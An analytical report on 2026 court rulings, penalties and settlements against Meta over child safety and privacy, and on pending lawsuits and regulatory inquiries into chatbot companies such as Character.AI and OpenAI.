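Gioino reports that employees calculated how Mark Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default would affect their ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. If Zuckerberg saw the figure before the rollout, he knew of a grave harm and went ahead. But encryption also protects messages from hackers, abusive partners and governments, so leaving Messenger unencrypted would have hurt other people. Encryption looks more like a painful trade-off than the friend suggestions do, since it's hard to think of anyone who benefits when Instagram introduces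 a predator to a teenager.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, then found that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. His finding covered both New Mexico's nuisance statute, which applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", and the older common-law version, which has no such requirement.

He had plenty of evidence that Meta knew about the risks. Witnesses described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and similar features "addictive-like". A 2020 presentation on teenage brains described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because of their appetite for novelty and reward. By August 2022, Meta's figures showed that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use.

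The court also had evidence of a workable alternative. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could optimize its recommendation systems for safety or well-being instead of engagement. But nuisance law didn't require the judge to identify an executive who had known all this and rejected a safer design. His ruling therefore supports the claim of deliberate tolerance on two of the three tests, but mostly leaves open who made the choice.

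The $567 million remedy was much smaller than the $3.7 billion the state had asked for (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court can order to clean up its emissions but not to shut down. Biedscheid accepted the analogy but used it against Meta, treating the harm to children as the pollution. He rejected a 15-year treatment plan because it would have covered harms that don't exist yet. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment.

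He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on the platforms, but did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll. Meta's rivals use those features too, and he thought restricting only Meta would harm it unfairly.

### How much of the case concerned chatbots

Very little of the money relates to chatbots. The jury's count concerned young people who used Meta's platforms without knowing the risks. Only one of the 79 numbered findings of fact in the judge's ruling is about chatbots. Jurors did hear that an unreleased Meta chatbot had failed its safety tests, and this may have affected their view of the company, but the verdict doesn't show what effect it had.

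The order on Meta's future conduct covers chatbots more directly, because it bans romantic and sexualized interactions with minors. It lasts five years, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. But the order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for making the changes and plans to appeal.

New Mexico had also asked the court to appoint a Child Safety Monitor, paid by Meta. The monitor would have been able to investigate the company's internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish findings. Insiders could then have reported to someone with more power to look inside the company than many government agencies have.

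Press accounts of the ruling don't make clear whether Biedscheid granted this. News From The States reports that Meta must provide written reports every six months on the abatement fund's status and progress, and an advocate quoted by ABC News welcomed the court's supervision. Both measures are useful, but neither gives a worried employee somewhere to report concerns. A company's reports on itself are also a poor way to find out what its managers have chosen not to investigate.

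### Los Angeles and the settlement with the states

The smallest award may come closest to a finding that companies deliberately tolerated harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and for failing to warn them. The jury awarded $6 million to a plaintiff called Kaley, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

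Half of the damages were punitive. California doesn't allow punitive damages for negligence alone, so the jury must have thought the companies' conduct was considerably worse than careless. Both companies said they would appeal, and one jury's verdict in one plaintiff's case doesn't settle the question for everyone else.

The settlement with the states involved far more money but produced no finding. A federal trial began in Oakland in August, and Zuckerberg was due to testify. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the deal ended the trial in its second week. Meta agreed to a daily time limit for children, better age checks, stronger parental controls and no push notifications during school hours.

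Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said Meta had "intentionally deceived the public", but he represented one side, and no jury decided the case. Meta could have had good reason to settle even if it expected to win, since it had estimated that penalties might reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible. The settlement gave the states a great deal of money and some safeguards, but it also meant the public would not hear the chief executive testify in the case about what he had known.

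### The $25 billion privacy penalty

New Mexico's privacy case against Meta produced the clearest finding of dishonesty, but the sum involved is the most questionable. The state sued in 2021, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside apps, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

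Judge Francis Mathew found that Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. It had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. He also quoted a private email about a privacy change. In it, Zuckerberg wanted users to be able to adjust their settings but added, "obviously don't encourage it."

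This evidence is unusually good because the promises continued after the warnings, and some of the people making those promises ran the company. It doesn't show what Meta knew about its chatbots, but it is a reason to check the company's public assurances about chatbots against its internal records.

For the penalty, the jury multiplied the number of misleading statements by their potential audience in New Mexico and reached about 43.9 million violations. That implies an average audience of about 1.7 million people for each of the 26 statements, which is more than the 1.4 million active Facebook users that the state had as of 2020, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

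Penalties for the violations came to $219.5 billion at $5,000 each. Mathew cut this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, saying the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered because of them. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asked how many times the same entity can dupe a single person.

I think Meta is largely right about the arithmetic, but its objection is only about how many people the falsehoods reached. The finding that Meta lied would stand even if the objection succeeded. Meta has said it will appeal, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thinks the appeal could take three or four years. Meanwhile, the bill grows by 15% a year, or roughly $10.3 million a day. Mathew has put off deciding whether to appoint an independent monitor in this case.

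### The chatbot cases

The lawsuits that are really about chatbots have produced no comparable findings.

| Case | Central claim | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI and Google | Companion chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and other harm | Settled in early 2026 on undisclosed terms |
| Raine family against OpenAI | OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged | OpenAI denied the allegations in November 2025 |
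| Tumbler Ridge victims against OpenAI | Managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police | OpenAI asked a US court to dismiss the suits in 2026 |
| Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI | ChatGPT allegedly helped the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University | Prosecutors are investigating |

The Character.AI settlements gave the families money without a public trial. They also ended the best opportunity to test the allegation that Google had refused to release a similar chatbot in 2021 because of its dangers. If Google's managers wrote down their reasons, those records would show what two of Character.AI's founders had heard before they started the company. Settlements are one reason outsiders know so little about what chatbot companies knew, though families have no duty to keep fighting for the sake of the public record.

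In the Raine case, the published rules support only part of the family's account, so a lot depends on OpenAI's internal messages. Even if those messages don't show that anyone senior understood the danger, the family may still be able to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

OpenAI has asked for the Tumbler Ridge suits to be dismissed. At this stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether the law would give them a remedy. A win for OpenAI might therefore mean only that it had no legal duty to call the police, and the case would not reveal whether an executive had rejected the investigators' advice. If the suits go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the investigators' recommendation and the reply to it.

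Florida's criminal inquiry is the most serious in form but perhaps the least likely to end in a finding. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in any of the civil cases. Most serious crimes also require proof of a guilty state of mind. A chatbot doesn't obviously have one, so the state would probably need to prove that a person at OpenAI had one, not just that ChatGPT gave somebody awful answers.

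### Immunity, free speech and causation

Meta's legal defenses have done badly so far, and the one based on Section 230 should be even weaker for chatbots. That federal law, from 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim generally has to sue the user rather than Meta.

Biedscheid applied a three-part test under which a company is immune if it runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. He decided that New Mexico was suing over the platforms' design, such as their notifications and recommendations, and not over users' posts. He relied partly on a 2021 case in which a federal appeals court refused Snapchat immunity over a filter that showed users' speed and allegedly encouraged reckless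 driving.

The New Mexico Department of Justice, which won the case, describes this as the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defense. The ruling could be overturned on appeal, but a chatbot company would still struggle with the last part of the test, because its own model writes the answers. It might argue that the user is the real author, having written the prompts or created the character. That argument seems much more plausible for a chatbot that repeats a user's words than for one that offers to draft a suicide note.

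Free speech is probably the better defense. Character.AI relied on it when Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed her ruling, and the question is still open.

Meta has made broader arguments about free speech. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the privacy lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). That argument is hard to accept for promises about users' data, since the law has long punished companies for lying about their products. It is more convincing for the jury's findings about hate speech and misinformation, because courts that judge how a platform describes its moderation could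 influence what it moderates.

Biedscheid tried to avoid the problem by not restricting specific content. His limits on chatbots are an exception, because they depend on what the chatbot and the user discuss. Meta could raise this on appeal, although a free speech argument is especially unlikely to succeed when it concerns sexual conversations with children.

The companies' strongest defense is often to dispute causation. In the New Mexico case, the health scientist Zachary Ward estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern wouldn't have had one without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and thought the evidence should be weighed as a whole.

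His conclusion that social media contributes to the problem is reasonable, but I'd put much less weight on the 21%. Ward drew heavily on a 2023 survey and adjusted for other factors recorded in it. Unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, which is hard to rule out with this kind of survey. The estimate also covers all social media. A 2024 study found that 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily, compared with 57% for TikTok and 73% for YouTube. Biedscheid answered that Meta only had to be a substantial cause, and several school officials had testified that Instagram was their worst problem.

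The families suing chatbot companies can't rely on population figures like these, because they have to show that a chatbot contributed to what one person did. But they have a transcript of the conversations, which the state mostly lacked. Biedscheid also applied the old rule that a defendant must take its victims as it finds them, so Meta was responsible even if New Mexico's teenagers were unusually vulnerable. Plaintiffs may well use the same argument for chatbot users who were already unwell.

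### Letters, orders and subpoenas

Officials reacted within days to the leak of Meta's content standards. Besides the letters from Senators Hawley and Markey, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies in August 2025 and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

A letter like this has no legal force, but it can later serve as evidence that the executives who received it had been warned about the danger of romantic chatbots. Hawley's request for the drafts of the standards could be more useful for understanding what happened earlier.

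In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI. It asked how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so receiving one isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

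The commission's 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are more pointed. In October of that year, CBS News reported that the commission had confirmed them as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law, and that it had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The commission could obtain a complete file on a decision, which plaintiffs rarely get. But it generally keeps what companies give it confidential, so outsiders may learn little unless it sues or publishes a report.

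Fortune (2026) reported in August that Torrez and New Mexico lawmakers were drafting two bills that would cover AI and chatbots as well as social media. He also wants to rewrite the consumer law behind both of his victories. Its $5,000 limit hasn't changed in more than 50 years.

### Penalties compared with profits

Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). That is about $164 million a day.

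| Outcome | Sum | Time Meta took to earn it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, including YouTube's share | $6 million | Less than an hour |
| New Mexico child safety, jury and judge | $942 million | 6 days |
| Settlement with the states | $17.1 billion | 104 days |
| New Mexico privacy penalty | $25 billion | 152 days |

AP noted that investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million. They could hardly ignore the whole list, which totals about $43 billion, or 72% of a year's profit. If an appeals court cut the privacy penalty to the $3.45 billion that Meta proposed, the total would fall to about $21.5 billion, or 36%.

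Comparing a penalty with a company's whole profit can mislead, because deterrence depends on how much the harmful conduct earned and how likely the company thought it was to have to pay. If a company sees a one in five chance of having to pay $942 million, the expected cost is $188 million, and a feature that earns more than that would be worth keeping on financial grounds alone. Years of appeals lower the cost further, unless interest accrues as quickly as it does in the privacy case.

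The known penalties involving chatbots are still close to zero. Biedscheid set no separate amount for them, and the Character.AI settlements are confidential. But the social media cases should worry chatbot companies' lawyers, because they show that jurors will punish a company over its own research. That concern could lead companies to make their products safer or to be more careful about what their staff write down.

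### Whether disclosure changed conduct

Companies have usually responded to publicity much faster than to litigation.

| Event | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters asks Meta about its content standards, August 2025 | Meta removes the passages on romantic chats with children | Within weeks |
| The Raine family sues OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | About five weeks |
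| The press reports on OpenAI's Tumbler Ridge decision, February 2026 | OpenAI tells Canada that it has revised its referral criteria | Within the month |
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | 13 months |
| New Mexico sues Meta, December 2023 | A judge orders limits on Meta's chatbots | 32 months, with no deadline |

The dates alone don't prove that publicity caused the changes. OpenAI says it had been refining its referral criteria for months, and a company can't build parental controls from scratch in five weeks. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters shortly before a trial, but it had promised better controls months earlier.

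Character.AI's ban is better evidence, because the company gave its reasons when it announced the ban in October 2025, mentioning recent news reports and questions from regulators. Meta's removal of its rule is also hard to explain except as a response to outside pressure, since it came only after a reporter asked.

The speed of these changes also bears on whether a safer product was workable earlier. If Meta could delete the rule within weeks, it could have done so in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported on its chatbots. Lawsuits are slower than news stories, but unlike news stories, they can force a company to hand over its emails and impose rules that last after the coverage ends.

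Disclosure can also make a company behave worse. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, says the company restricted its research after the Instagram leak of 2021. Meta denies this. If he is right, the leak that gave the states much of their case also led Meta to collect less evidence that could be used in a future case.
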